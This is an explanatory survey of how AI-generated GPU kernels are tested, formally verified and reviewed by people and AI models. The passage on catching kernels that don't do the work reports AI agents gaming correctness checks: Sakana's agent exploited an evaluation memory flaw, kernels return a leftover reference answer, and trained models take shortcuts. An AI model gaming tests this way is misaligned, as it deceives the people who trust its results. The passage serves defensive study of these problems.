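Even a kernel without any hack can pass all four versions of the inputs and fail later. Softmax calculates the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials in the row:

softmax(xᵢ) = e^(xᵢ) / Σ e^(xⱼ)

Suppose a model translates this formula directly into code. In KernelBench-Verified, the scores would lie between −1 and 3. Since e³ is about 20, the exponentials in even a very long row would add up to only a few million, and the kernel would pass.

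The largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and its natural logarithm is about 88.7. The exponential of any score above about 88.7 overflows, and the computer stores infinity. For a row with scores of 100, 99 and 98, the kernel divides infinity by infinity, which gives "not a number" (NaN). Most later calculations that use a NaN also produce NaN, so one bad row can ruin the model's entire output.

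The fix is to subtract the largest score, m, from every score first. This doesn't change the answer, because it divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, eᵐ:

e^(xᵢ − m) / Σ e^(xⱼ − m) = e^(xᵢ) / Σ e^(xⱼ)

| Score | Exponential, direct | As stored in 32 bits | Exponential after subtracting 100 | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | infinity | 1 | 0.665 |
| 99 | 9.9 × 10⁴² | infinity | 0.368 | 0.245 |
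| 98 | 3.6 × 10⁴² | infinity | 0.135 | 0.090 |

Subtracting the largest score from every score makes the largest exponential 1, so nothing overflows. The sum is then at least 1, so the kernel can't divide by zero. Without the subtraction, it would divide by zero if every score were below about −104, because all the exponentials would round to zero.

In a long row, the sum can overflow before any single exponential does. With 393,216 equal scores, the largest score that avoids overflow drops from 88.7 to about 75.8. If the kernel stores exponentials in half precision, a 16-bit format, a single score above about 11.1 causes overflow.

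Adding the same number to every score in a row shouldn't change the result, so a good test for this bug is to add 100 to a row, then subtract 200 from it, and check that the probabilities stay the same. But someone has to know enough about softmax to think of this test. Finding the largest score also takes extra work, so a model optimizing a kernel for speed may leave that step out.

### Catching kernels that don't do the work

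The best-known early case of reward hacking in kernels involved Sakana AI, a Japanese company. In February 2025, it announced an agent called the AI CUDA Engineer and claimed that the agent's kernels could be 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Within days, outside programmers reran some of the kernels, and one reported a threefold slowdown. Sakana then withdrew the claims and acknowledged that its agent had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

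A generated kernel can pass a test without calculating anything if the test runs the reference implementation first and then frees the memory that holds the answer. The kernel may then receive the same block of memory and return the answer already in it. Testers can prevent this by running the kernel first or by overwriting the memory with junk.

Newer test systems have added defences against shortcuts, and *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses three. A source scan rejects code that calls forbidden functions, such as the PyTorch operation it is supposed to replace. A replay test swaps the generated kernel for one that does nothing and runs the program again. If the output is the same, the kernel wasn't contributing to it. Finally, a profiler records what the GPU actually runs, and the system checks that the kernel is in that record. These checks caught 13 shortcuts when models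 had one attempt at each task and 30 when they had five.

Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add an AI judge in *TritonRL* because simple source checks can miss a kernel that only copies data while PyTorch does the real calculation. They found that two models trained to write kernels took such shortcuts more often than the general models they came from. Training that rewards a model for passing weak tests can therefore make its kernels less trustworthy. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) also use an AI judge in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, and they analyze whether the program can ever reach the generated code.

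These defences mostly show whether the kernel did some work, not whether the work was right. The softmax kernel whose rows summed to 384 called no forbidden function, and replacing it with an empty kernel would have changed the output. Zang and colleagues' profiler check works only on Nvidia chips. One agent in their study solved 87% of the tasks on Nvidia hardware but only 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX, so the defences are weaker on hardware where kernels can fail more often.

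AI judges can spot errors that tests miss, but they often flag different kernels. In the audit of 453 kernels, at least one judge flagged 48, and both flagged only six, two of which were fine. One of the judges, GPT-5.5, had written some of the kernels it judged. A flag from either judge is a good reason for a person to review the kernel, but if neither flags it, that is not strong evidence that the kernel is correct.

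### What a numerical fault costs in service

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how hard a small numerical fault can be to find once a model is in use. A generated GPU kernel could fail in a similar way, though this fault occurred on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and Anthropic did not attribute it to AI-written code.

Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and choosing among the likely ones. Anthropic's code calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, but the compiler moved some steps to 32 bits to save time. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005, both round to about 0.4004 in bf16, while in 32 bits the first is larger. The most likely token can therefore differ between steps, and in Claude's case this sometimes removed the top token from the choices.

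Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

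Anthropic had run benchmarks and released its changes to a small group first, but neither step caught the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so its benchmark scores hardly changed. After users complained, Anthropic withdrew the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also withdrew the change for Sonnet 4, although it never reproduced the fault there. The company then switched to the exact method, even though it was slightly slower.

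The postmortem doesn't give the financial cost of this fault or the share of requests it affected. The consequences it describes are more than a week of worse answers, a long investigation complicated by two other bugs, and some lost efficiency. A staged release gave little protection because the errors were rare and looked like ordinary variation in quality.

### When a person must read the kernel

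Some kernels don't need human review. If each output depends on only one input, as in ReLU, a tester can try every possible value. A 16-bit format has only 65,536 values, and all 4.3 billion 32-bit values fit in the memory of one large GPU. Running this test at the sizes production will use, plus a few awkward sizes, leaves little for a reviewer to find.

A person should read any kernel that uses shared memory, a small, fast store through which copies of the kernel exchange results. Each copy has to wait until the others have finished writing before it reads. If the model leaves out one of these waits, it creates a data race, in which the result depends on which copy runs first. The kernel may pass every test and then fail on a busier chip. Even if the timing were the same in deployment, 1,000 clean runs would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, or 3,000 wrong results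 in a million uses. The reader should check for a wait between every write to shared memory and any read that depends on it.

A person also needs to read any new reduction, which is code that combines many numbers into one, such as a sum or an average. The reader should check whether the kernel subtracts nearly equal numbers, as in the variance example, and how many digits it keeps in the running total. If a kernel keeps a total in bf16 and repeatedly adds 1, the total gets stuck at 256, because the format can't represent 257. A test on rows of 200 numbers wouldn't reveal this. If the kernel instead calls a well-tested library for the reduction, the reader only needs to check that the call is correct.

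Someone should also read the kernel if it may receive values outside the tested range. The team can record the largest and smallest values that reach the operation in its real model and extend the tests to cover them. But a model's internal values can change during training, so they may later fall outside the recorded range. The reviewer should look for exponentials, divisions, square roots and logarithms, and check what happens with very large values, zero and negative values.

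The last reason to have a person read the kernel is cost. Suppose a faulty kernel would waste a fifth of a $10 million training run before anyone noticed. If 2.6% of kernels that pass their tests are wrong, as in the audit, and a reader finds half of the faults, reading the kernel saves 0.026 × 0.5 × $2 million = $26,000 on average. That would pay for several days of a specialist's time. Many wrong kernels would do less damage, but the saving is large enough to leave a wide margin over the cost of reading. For a kernel in a safety function, such as a car's pedestrian detection, the decision should depend on the worst plausible consequence, and a person should read the kernel however cheap or well tested it is.

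The reviewer has to be someone who writes kernels, since a general programmer could easily overlook a missing wait or an unsafe exponential. A team without such a person can keep using the PyTorch version. On a large language model, that would mean forgoing a saving of only 1% to 3% of the running time, by Agarwal and colleagues' estimates.

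## Proving generated code correct, and what people must still check

A missing wait in a kernel that uses shared memory is hard to spot and may never show up in a test. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows how a machine-checked proof can find one, using the example of a kernel of about 300 lines that multiplies two matrices.

The kernel works in 16 passes. In each pass, a group of 32 threads (copies of the program running side by side) loads a slice of each matrix into shared memory, multiplies the slices and adds the result to a running total. The next pass reuses the same shared memory, so each pass must end with a barrier, an instruction that makes every thread wait for the others. If the model leaves out the barrier, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower thread is still reading.

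PTX, the low-level Nvidia language this kernel is written in, doesn't guarantee that the threads will finish reading in time, even if they always do on the GPU that runs the tests. A proof has to cover every input and every timing the language allows, so it exposes this data race.

### How LARK builds a proof

LARK uses Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Language models write most of the argument, but Lean's check alone determines whether it is valid.

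People do their part before any kernel exists. They settle on a machine model (a mathematical description of a GPU's memory, threads and barriers) and on the exact meaning of each operation. They also test each operation's definition against a real GPU on random numbers, which exposed a definition that used eˣ for an instruction that calculates 2ˣ. The PyTorch reference code needs a Lean version too, which an agent writes and a program compares with PyTorch on random inputs.

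A translator, which is ordinary software and not a language model, expresses each kernel in terms of the machine model. It then turns the result back into text, which must match the original kernel byte for byte. The translator rejects any kernel that contains an operation nobody has defined.

LARK next checks for races. Barriers divide a kernel's run into phases. For any two threads a and b in the same phase, let W be the set of memory locations a thread writes and R the set it reads. Lean must accept a proof that

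W(a) ∩ W(b) = ∅ and W(a) ∩ R(b) = ∅

The proof requires that no thread write to a location that another thread reads or writes in the same phase. Without its barrier, the matrix kernel reads one slice and writes the next in the same phase, so the sets of locations read and written overlap. LARK then reports two conflicting threads and the memory cell involved. With the barrier restored, the reads and writes fall into different phases and the proof succeeds.

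Proving there are no races also makes the rest of the work manageable. If threads never touch each other's data within a phase, running them one after another gives the same result as running them together, so nobody has to consider every order in which the threads could run.

An agent then rewrites the kernel's long list of operations as a shorter program with loops, and proves that the two do the same thing. Finally, agents prove that the shorter program matches PyTorch. For the matrix kernel, they can do this by induction. Each entry of the result is a sum of 256 products, and each pass adds 16 of them. If the total is right after the first pass and each further pass keeps it right, it is right after all 16.

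When Lean finds an error in a proof, LARK returns the error to the agent, which tries again. An agent can waste a lot of money this way, but it can't get a wrong kernel accepted by proving something easier, because it doesn't choose the statement it has to prove.

### The equivalence theorem

For every input x and every starting state σ of the machine, Lean has to accept a proof that

In(σ, x) ⇒ K(σ)↓ and Out(K(σ)) = S(x)

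In(σ, x) means the GPU's memory holds x in the agreed places and the launch uses the agreed number of threads. K(σ)↓ means the kernel K, started from σ, finishes without a fault. Out reads the result from the agreed place in memory, and S(x) is the PyTorch reference's output for x.

A kernel can fool tests by returning an answer that the reference implementation left in memory. Such a kernel gives the right result from only some starting states, so the theorem, which covers every starting state, is false for it and cannot be proved.

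### What LARK has proved so far

Zhang, Nie and colleagues tried LARK on twelve single-operator kernels in each of three languages: PTX, CUDA and AMD's HIP. They gave every model the same kernels to verify.

| Model writing the proofs | PTX | CUDA | HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
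| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five fused kernels, which combine several operations, while GLM 5.3 proved one. These rates measure how often a model finishes a proof, not how often AI-written kernels are correct. On PTX, GLM 5.3 failed to prove a batched matrix multiplication and a type of convolution because the run reached its spending limit, and nothing suggested that either kernel was wrong. A team that gets no proof therefore learns little about the kernel unless LARK also finds a concrete fault.

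The researchers also planted one bug in each of 42 copies of verified kernels, for example by changing a plus to a minus or removing a barrier. LARK accepted none of them.

They then ran LARK on ten production kernels from widely used open-source projects. LARK verified nine and rejected the tenth, a softmax from the llm.c project, because of a data race. In the softmax's last pass, one thread reads an output cell that another thread may be writing at the same time. The first thread discards the value, so the race doesn't affect the answer and comparing outputs could not reveal it. A one-line change removed the race, and LARK verified the new version.

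Each of the nine verified kernels is a version of the code its project ships, which the researchers had to rewrite to suit LARK. In eight of them, the rewriting changed what the code does. Most of these changes were small, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, but one kernel lost the step that unpacks its compressed 4-bit weights. The theorem is about the rewritten version, so a team that ships the original kernel has to check these differences itself.

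### The trust boundary

A proof's trust boundary is the set of assumptions that people must check because the proof doesn't. LARK makes few such assumptions, and most are the same for every kernel, so people can review those once instead of reading every kernel. Some of the assumptions matter a great deal, however.

The largest gap is rounding, because LARK treats numbers as exact. The softmax that overflows at scores above 88.7 equals the safe version in exact arithmetic, so the theorem doesn't distinguish them. The same is true of the variance formula that returned 0 instead of 1. Teams still need to test even verified kernels with large, small and awkward values.

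LARK's model also has unlimited memory. If a kernel writes its answer correctly and then writes one extra number past the end of its allocated memory, the theorem still holds. On a real GPU, that write could crash the program or damage other data.

The formal model may also differ from the hardware. Its definitions of the operations matched a GPU on the random numbers people tried, but they could differ on others. The inference that order doesn't matter if there are no races relies on published theory that nobody has proved in Lean for this model. The proof covers only the kernel's text, so a compiler can still introduce a fault, as happened in Anthropic's token-selection code.

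LARK cannot verify kernels that use the bf16 number format, which is common in AI models, or the asynchronous instructions behind some of the fastest kernels on recent Nvidia chips. In LARK's tests, Nvidia's own batched matrix multiplication, which uses such instructions, ran 1.3 times as fast as the PTX kernel and 2.3 times as fast as the CUDA kernel.

### Other ways to verify a kernel

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, proves less than LARK about most kernels but covers one of LARK's gaps. Its agents annotate CUDA kernels for VerCors, a program that checks memory use through permissions. A thread needs full permission to write to a memory location, but any fraction of that permission is enough to read it. The fractions for a location can't add up to more than one, so no thread can write to it while another reads it. VerCors also checks that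 every access stays within the allocated memory.

ProofWright established both kinds of safety for 74 of 100 single-operation kernels, taking an average of about three minutes each. It was able to prove that a kernel computes the right function in only 14 of the 100 cases, all of them kernels in which each thread produces one output by itself. For those 14, a model translated the mathematical specification into annotations, and people had to check the translation by hand.

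Even the narrower guarantee is useful. GPT-4.1 wrote a sigmoid kernel in which several threads write to the same output cell only when the input's length isn't a multiple of four. The kernel compiled and passed repeated tests, and Nvidia's race detector missed the fault.

A newer system, described in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026), deals with rounding by comparing kernels with PyTorch in 32-bit arithmetic instead of exact arithmetic. Claude Opus 5 proved equivalence for all 30 kernels it attempted, and for 22 of them it proved safety in the same attempt. GPT-5.6 Terra proved equivalence for 18 kernels, and safety in the same attempt for 11 of them.

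This method found faults that a proof in exact arithmetic would miss. Computers store both 0 and −0, and one of Opus 5's ReLU kernels returned −0 where PyTorch returns 0. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a softmax that ignored invalid values (NaNs) when finding the largest score, while the reference passes them on. Ignoring NaNs can hide a failure earlier in the model.

The proof requires the kernel to round exactly as the reference does, so a kernel that adds numbers in a different order, as many fast kernels do, would normally fail even if its answer is just as accurate. The method also treats functions such as the exponential as black boxes and assumes that PyTorch and the kernel use the same version of each.

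| | ProofWright | LARK | Browne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out data races | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a separate proof |
| Rules out accesses outside allocated memory | Yes | No | Yes, with a separate proof |
| Arithmetic | Exact | Exact | 32-bit, with rounding |
| Best result for matching PyTorch | 14 of 100 | 10 of 12 single, 5 of 5 fused | 30 of 30 |

The success rates aren't directly comparable, because each group chose different kernels and used different models.

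### Verified code beyond GPUs

Researchers have tested models on ordinary programs in three main verification languages: Dafny, Verus (which checks Rust programs) and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the reasoning, with hints from the programmer. Lean usually needs a more explicit proof.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models a formal specification and asked for a program and a proof that the program met it. Models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Yao (2026) later reported, in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark when it could search Lean's mathematical library and had up to 50 model calls per task.

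Most models still fail on harder problems. *VeriContest* (2026) tests models on programming competition problems in Rust, using the Verus verifier. The best scores were 97.51% for writing code from a description, 57.16% for writing the specification and 13.82% for proving given code correct. When a model had to produce all three, the best result was 6.76%.

A verified program may also be useless in practice. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that an agent verified 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition tasks, but only six of those programs passed the competition's own tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. Proving that a program gives the right answer doesn't limit how long it takes, unless the specification includes a time limit.

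### Does proof move the review to the specification?

If a machine can check that code meets its specification, people may only need to review the specification. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write specifications instead of programs. That idea is already fairly convincing for GPU kernels. The specification of the matrix kernel is a short piece of PyTorch that most AI engineers can read in seconds, and it stays the same however often a model rewrites the 300 lines that implement it.

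Most software has no such reference, and a specification can easily permit the wrong program. Suppose the online shop specifies that its retry code must never charge a customer twice for one order. A program that never charges anyone meets this requirement. Adding "and must charge once if the provider accepts the payment" rules that program out, but someone has to notice that this requirement is missing.

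Models often write specifications that are too weak, or none at all. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming problems with an existing Dafny method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those didn't state what the result should be. Dafny had proved other things about them, such as that they eventually stop. People who saw only the acceptance rate would probably have assumed that Dafny had proved much more.

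The researchers also built a stricter system that ties every proof to a separate specification. Even so, 11.48% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.82% on another. The most likely reason is that the specifications didn't match what the problems required, though some failures could have other causes, such as a mistake in the tests. For example, a program may be meant to return the largest number in a list, while its specification only requires a result of at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 can then be proved correct because 0 meets the specification, even though the right answer is 7.

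A model that has seen faulty code may build the fault into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for incorrect programs. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of these programs. For a smaller number, they wrote one that let the wrong program pass. In one group of these, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 specifications that followed the program's mistake and 12 that were merely too weak. Whoever writes the specification should therefore work from the requirement without seeing the code, for the same reason that the code's author shouldn't be its only reviewer.

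People make such mistakes too. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their benchmark's translated specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. The translating models introduced some of these faults, but others were already in the human-written originals.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the argument. Proof removes the need to compare every line with the specification, but reviewing the specification is demanding, and for business software it may be as hard as reviewing the code. Testing the specification can help. VeriContest does this by checking that a specification accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. For the shop, a reviewer could list five things the payment code must never do and check that the specification forbids each one.

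### When a proof is worth the cost

With GLM 5.3, LARK's model fees came to about $73 for each kernel it proved. People's time costs more. Suppose a specialist spends a day, at $1,000, adapting the kernel and checking the assumptions, and the fees are $100. If 2.6% of kernels that pass their tests are wrong, as in the KernelBench-Verified audit, and the proof would catch half of those, it pays for itself when a fault would cost

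$1,100 ÷ (0.026 × 0.5) ≈ $85,000

The kernel that could waste $2 million of a training run is far above that threshold. Tests are enough for a kernel in a weekend experiment. These figures exclude the work of building the tools. Adding CUDA to LARK took up to 39 working days, which makes sense for a company with hundreds of kernels but not for a team with three.

Once a proof has ruled out races, the specialist no longer has to trace every barrier and can instead check overflow, rounding and the range of inputs, which LARK doesn't cover. If the specialist's time is scarce, ProofWright's three-minute safety check is a sensible minimum for any kernel that uses shared memory.

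In ordinary software, a proof is worth considering for small pieces of code with clear rules and serious consequences if they fail, such as the part of a payment system that prevents double charges. It is rarely worthwhile for a web page or an internal report, where the requirements change often and mistakes are easy to fix.

Testing can't show that failures are rare enough for life-critical code, and a proof is one of the few ways to get strong evidence about untested inputs. Chatterjee and colleagues argue for formal guarantees before anyone uses AI-written kernels in cars or aircraft. That seems right if someone other than the specification's author reviews the specification and every assumption in the trust boundary. A kernel for a car's pedestrian detector would also need a proof that it stays within its memory and numerical tests on the actual chip. LARK's theorem doesn't replace either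 of these.

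## What human and AI reviewers catch and miss

Even when a kernel has been verified, someone still has to read its specification and assumptions, and most software has no proof at all. How well review protects against faults depends on the kind of fault, how fast the reviewer reads and what they are looking for.

### How much careful reading finds

Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspections at IBM in the 1970s. Several engineers prepared separately and then went through the code together, at roughly 150 statements an hour. In 2001, Barry Boehm and Victor Basili concluded from decades of such work that peer reviews catch about 60% of defects, though the results they drew on ranged from 31% to 93%. Researchers can count only the defects that someone eventually finds, so the true share is probably lower.

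SmartBear, which sells review software, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006. It advised reviewers to read at most 400 lines in one sitting, and no faster than 500 lines an hour. Earlier examples assumed that a reviewer finds half of all serious defects. That is reasonable for reading at this pace, but too generous for a five-minute skim.

All these figures come from human-written code. There seem to be no controlled experiments yet that count how many faults people find in AI-written code, so these rates are the best guide. People may find a somewhat smaller share of the faults in generated code, because it gives them fewer signs of where its author struggled.

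Reading code works well for finding faults that show in a few neighbouring lines, such as a wrong variable or an inverted condition. It also improves code that already works. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of open-source projects in which most changes resulting from reviews improved structure or documentation rather than fixing faulty behaviour. It also cites an experiment in which people spent about as long reviewing code with logical errors as code without them, so reviewers can't count on slowing down where there is an error.

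Concurrency faults are much harder to see, because a reader follows one order of events at a time. If two threads each take ten steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and the fault may occur in only one of them. A person can't picture all the orders but can check that the code follows a rule, such as requiring a wait between every write to shared memory and the next read.

Edge cases are easy to miss for a similar reason. People tend to follow a typical input through the code, so they can overlook cases such as an empty list. A reviewer who asks at each step what happens with zero items, one item or far too many will find more edge cases, but a test can check those inputs faster and more reliably.

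A missing requirement is the hardest defect to find because none of the existing code is wrong. For example, the online shop's retry code doesn't handle a payment that went through even though the reply was lost. Reading the code gives a reviewer no reason to think of this case, but they would probably think of it if they started by asking how a customer could pay twice.

### What an "AI-generated" label does to a reader

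Khojah and colleagues tested whether people read code differently when they believe a model wrote it. The 32 practitioners in the study came from 20 organisations and had seven years' experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. The files averaged 77 lines and each review was limited to ten minutes, so people read at least about 460 lines an hour.

The researchers planted faults in human-written code from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021. They labelled some segments of this code as the work of an invented tool called CodeForgeAI and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each segment carried the label for only some participants, so any difference came from the label rather than the code.

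Participants looked at labelled code for longer. They spent about 5 seconds more than the usual 15 on a six-line segment, and about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%, on a more complex 25-line segment. For very short pieces of code, the label made almost no difference.

The label didn't change how far people's eyes jumped. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest scanning, so the researchers concluded that people took more time but were no more thorough. That conclusion is a little too strong, because jump length is an indirect measure, and someone who looks at a line for longer may be thinking harder about it. In an earlier study the researchers cite, people who looked longer at faulty code also found more faults.

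The experiment can't settle the question because the researchers didn't measure how many planted faults people found. They also told participants that nobody would assess their performance, which may have made some of them less careful than they would be at work.

The interviews suggest that the label changed what some people looked for. Twenty of the 32 said they judged all the code the same way. The other 12 used different criteria, depending on what they expected from AI. Those who trusted it looked mainly for poor style and inconsistency, and those who distrusted it checked the logic. A reviewer who trusts a model too much may therefore spend the extra seconds on details such as variable names. Many companies tell staff in their policies to be careful with AI-written code but don't explain what to check, so reviewers decide based on their own expectations.

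### When output doubled at one company

Experiments that give reviewers one file and a quiet room don't reproduce the queue they face at work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI.

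Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests a month slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Total volume had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
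|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing, but a reviewer who finds a serious defect normally reports it.

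Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, because if half the new code had been broken, engineers would have reversed many more changes.

Revert rates aren't sensitive enough to show a moderate decline, though. Suppose 5% of changes have a serious defect, and human reviewers catch half of these defects in the changes they comment on and none elsewhere. When the share of changes with their comments drops from 39% to 21%, the share of all changes that reach users with a serious defect rises from 4.0% to 4.5%. If engineers revert one in ten of those, reverts rise from 40 to 45 per 10,000 changes, which would be hard to notice in a monthly chart. The AI reviewers may have caught enough defects to cancel out or reverse that rise, but the revert rate wouldn't show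 that either.

Revert rates also leave out faults that nobody has noticed and faults that engineers repair without undoing the change. They don't reflect growth in volume either. With 3.1 times as many changes, the number of escaped defects in this example grows about 3.4 times, even though the share of changes with escaped defects barely rises. A company that wants to know whether its reviews still work should plant known faults or recheck a sample of approved changes.

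AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

Human review of AI-written code is also inconsistent in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from organisations that develop AI. About 80% of ordinary pull requests had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

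Contributors who know a project least may get the least scrutiny when they work with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with an AI closed without an explicit review, and that projects approved them faster when the contributor had little or no ownership of the code. When people wrote pull requests alone, those with little or no ownership waited longer for approval. Outsiders using AI may have been approved faster because they were given easier tasks, but an outsider using an agent is the least likely to notice a broken assumption.

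### How often an AI reviewer passes wrong code

AI tools now do much of the reviewing that people no longer get to, so their error rates matter as much as human ones. Older models were only moderately good at it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 492 pieces of AI-written code. GPT-4o was right about whether the code worked in 68.5% of cases, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 63.9%.

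*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a harder test, run in November 2026. It used 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a popular framework for building websites. All 90 passed the usual tests, but stricter tests or a comparison with the official fix showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the whole codebase and run their own tests, but had no internet access.

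| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | 0.4 cents |
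| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. At low effort, Opus sometimes gave its verdict without reasoning first, and in each of those cases it accepted the patch.

The models often described the defect and then accepted the patch. In 495 reviews of wrong patches across all settings, they accepted the patch 290 times. They fully identified the defect in 111 of those 290 reviews and partly identified it in another 64. Of all 495 reviews, 52% fully identified the defect, but only 29% both identified it and rejected the patch. A team that looks only at the verdict therefore misses many of the defects the reviewer found. Requiring someone to address each reported concern before the merge is safer. This would also create extra work on good patches, and the researchers didn't measure how often the models raised minor concerns about those.

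In many cases, the model may have been right to accept the patch. The stricter tests came from Django's official fix, which can include changes that nobody requested. The researchers had Opus itself compare the tests with the original bug reports. It judged that only 6 of the 55 wrong patches clearly broke a stated requirement, and that in 32 cases the report didn't call for the tested behaviour. Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one of the six. This is encouraging, but six patches is a very small sample, and no person checked Opus's classifications.

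Familiarity with the code didn't seem to help. Opus's training data evidently included many of Django's fixes, because Opus could reproduce 67% of their changed lines from the bug report alone, excluding lines already in the report. When Opus drew on memorized fixes in its reviews, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% in its other reviews. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix, but the bugs in those reviews may also have been harder to judge.

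Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software runs an AI review before every code upload. That gives them a reason to favour AI reviews, but their main finding isn't flattering to such reviews, and they registered their plan for the Opus tests in advance.

At medium effort, Opus caught 53% of the wrong patches. If 5% of changes have a serious defect and false alarms cost nothing, a 9.5-cent review with that catch rate pays for itself when a defect would cost at least about $4. False alarms cost more than the review itself. If each one takes $25 of an engineer's time, the threshold rises to about $55, which is still lower than for almost any human review. An AI review therefore makes sense for nearly every change, but high-stakes changes need additional checks because the AI misses about half of the faults.

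AI reviewers are also weak on rules that don't appear in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which each of five functions contained one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook errors in every run, including an off-by-one mistake and a wrong leap-year rule. Other bugs broke conventions of a particular trade. One function called for aircraft maintenance only when both the flight hours and the number of flights had reached their limits, when either should have been enough. A model can't recognize this kind of bug unless it knows the rule or someone supplies it. In a further experiment with four models, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the rule was.

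### Rejecting code that is right

False alarms also waste money and can do damage if somebody "fixes" working code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain and repair the problem, perhaps because asking for a repair implies that the code is faulty.

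In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus rejected only 6% of correct patches. The newer models probably explain part of the difference from Jin and Chen's results, but they also worked under better conditions. Jin and Chen's models judged code without running it, while the Claude 5.5 reviewers could run it to test their suspicions. The Claude reviewers were also instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Of their 232 rejections, 216 included a reproduction of the problem (an input with its result, or a command with its output). In 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer had found a real flaw that Django's official fix shares.

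A team can reduce false alarms by requiring evidence for a model's complaints. Jin and Chen propose checking each complaint by running the original code and the model's repaired version on the same tests. If both pass, the complaint needs better support. But the tests can miss a real fault, so someone should still read the complaint when the code is important.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that models make errors when a review continues over several rounds of corrections. They sometimes kept reporting a defect after the programmer had fixed it, because they relied on old comments or outdated code. They also sometimes lost track of defects that remained. Keeping a separate list of open problems and checking each against the newest version of the code would guard against both errors.

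### Should a different model do the review?

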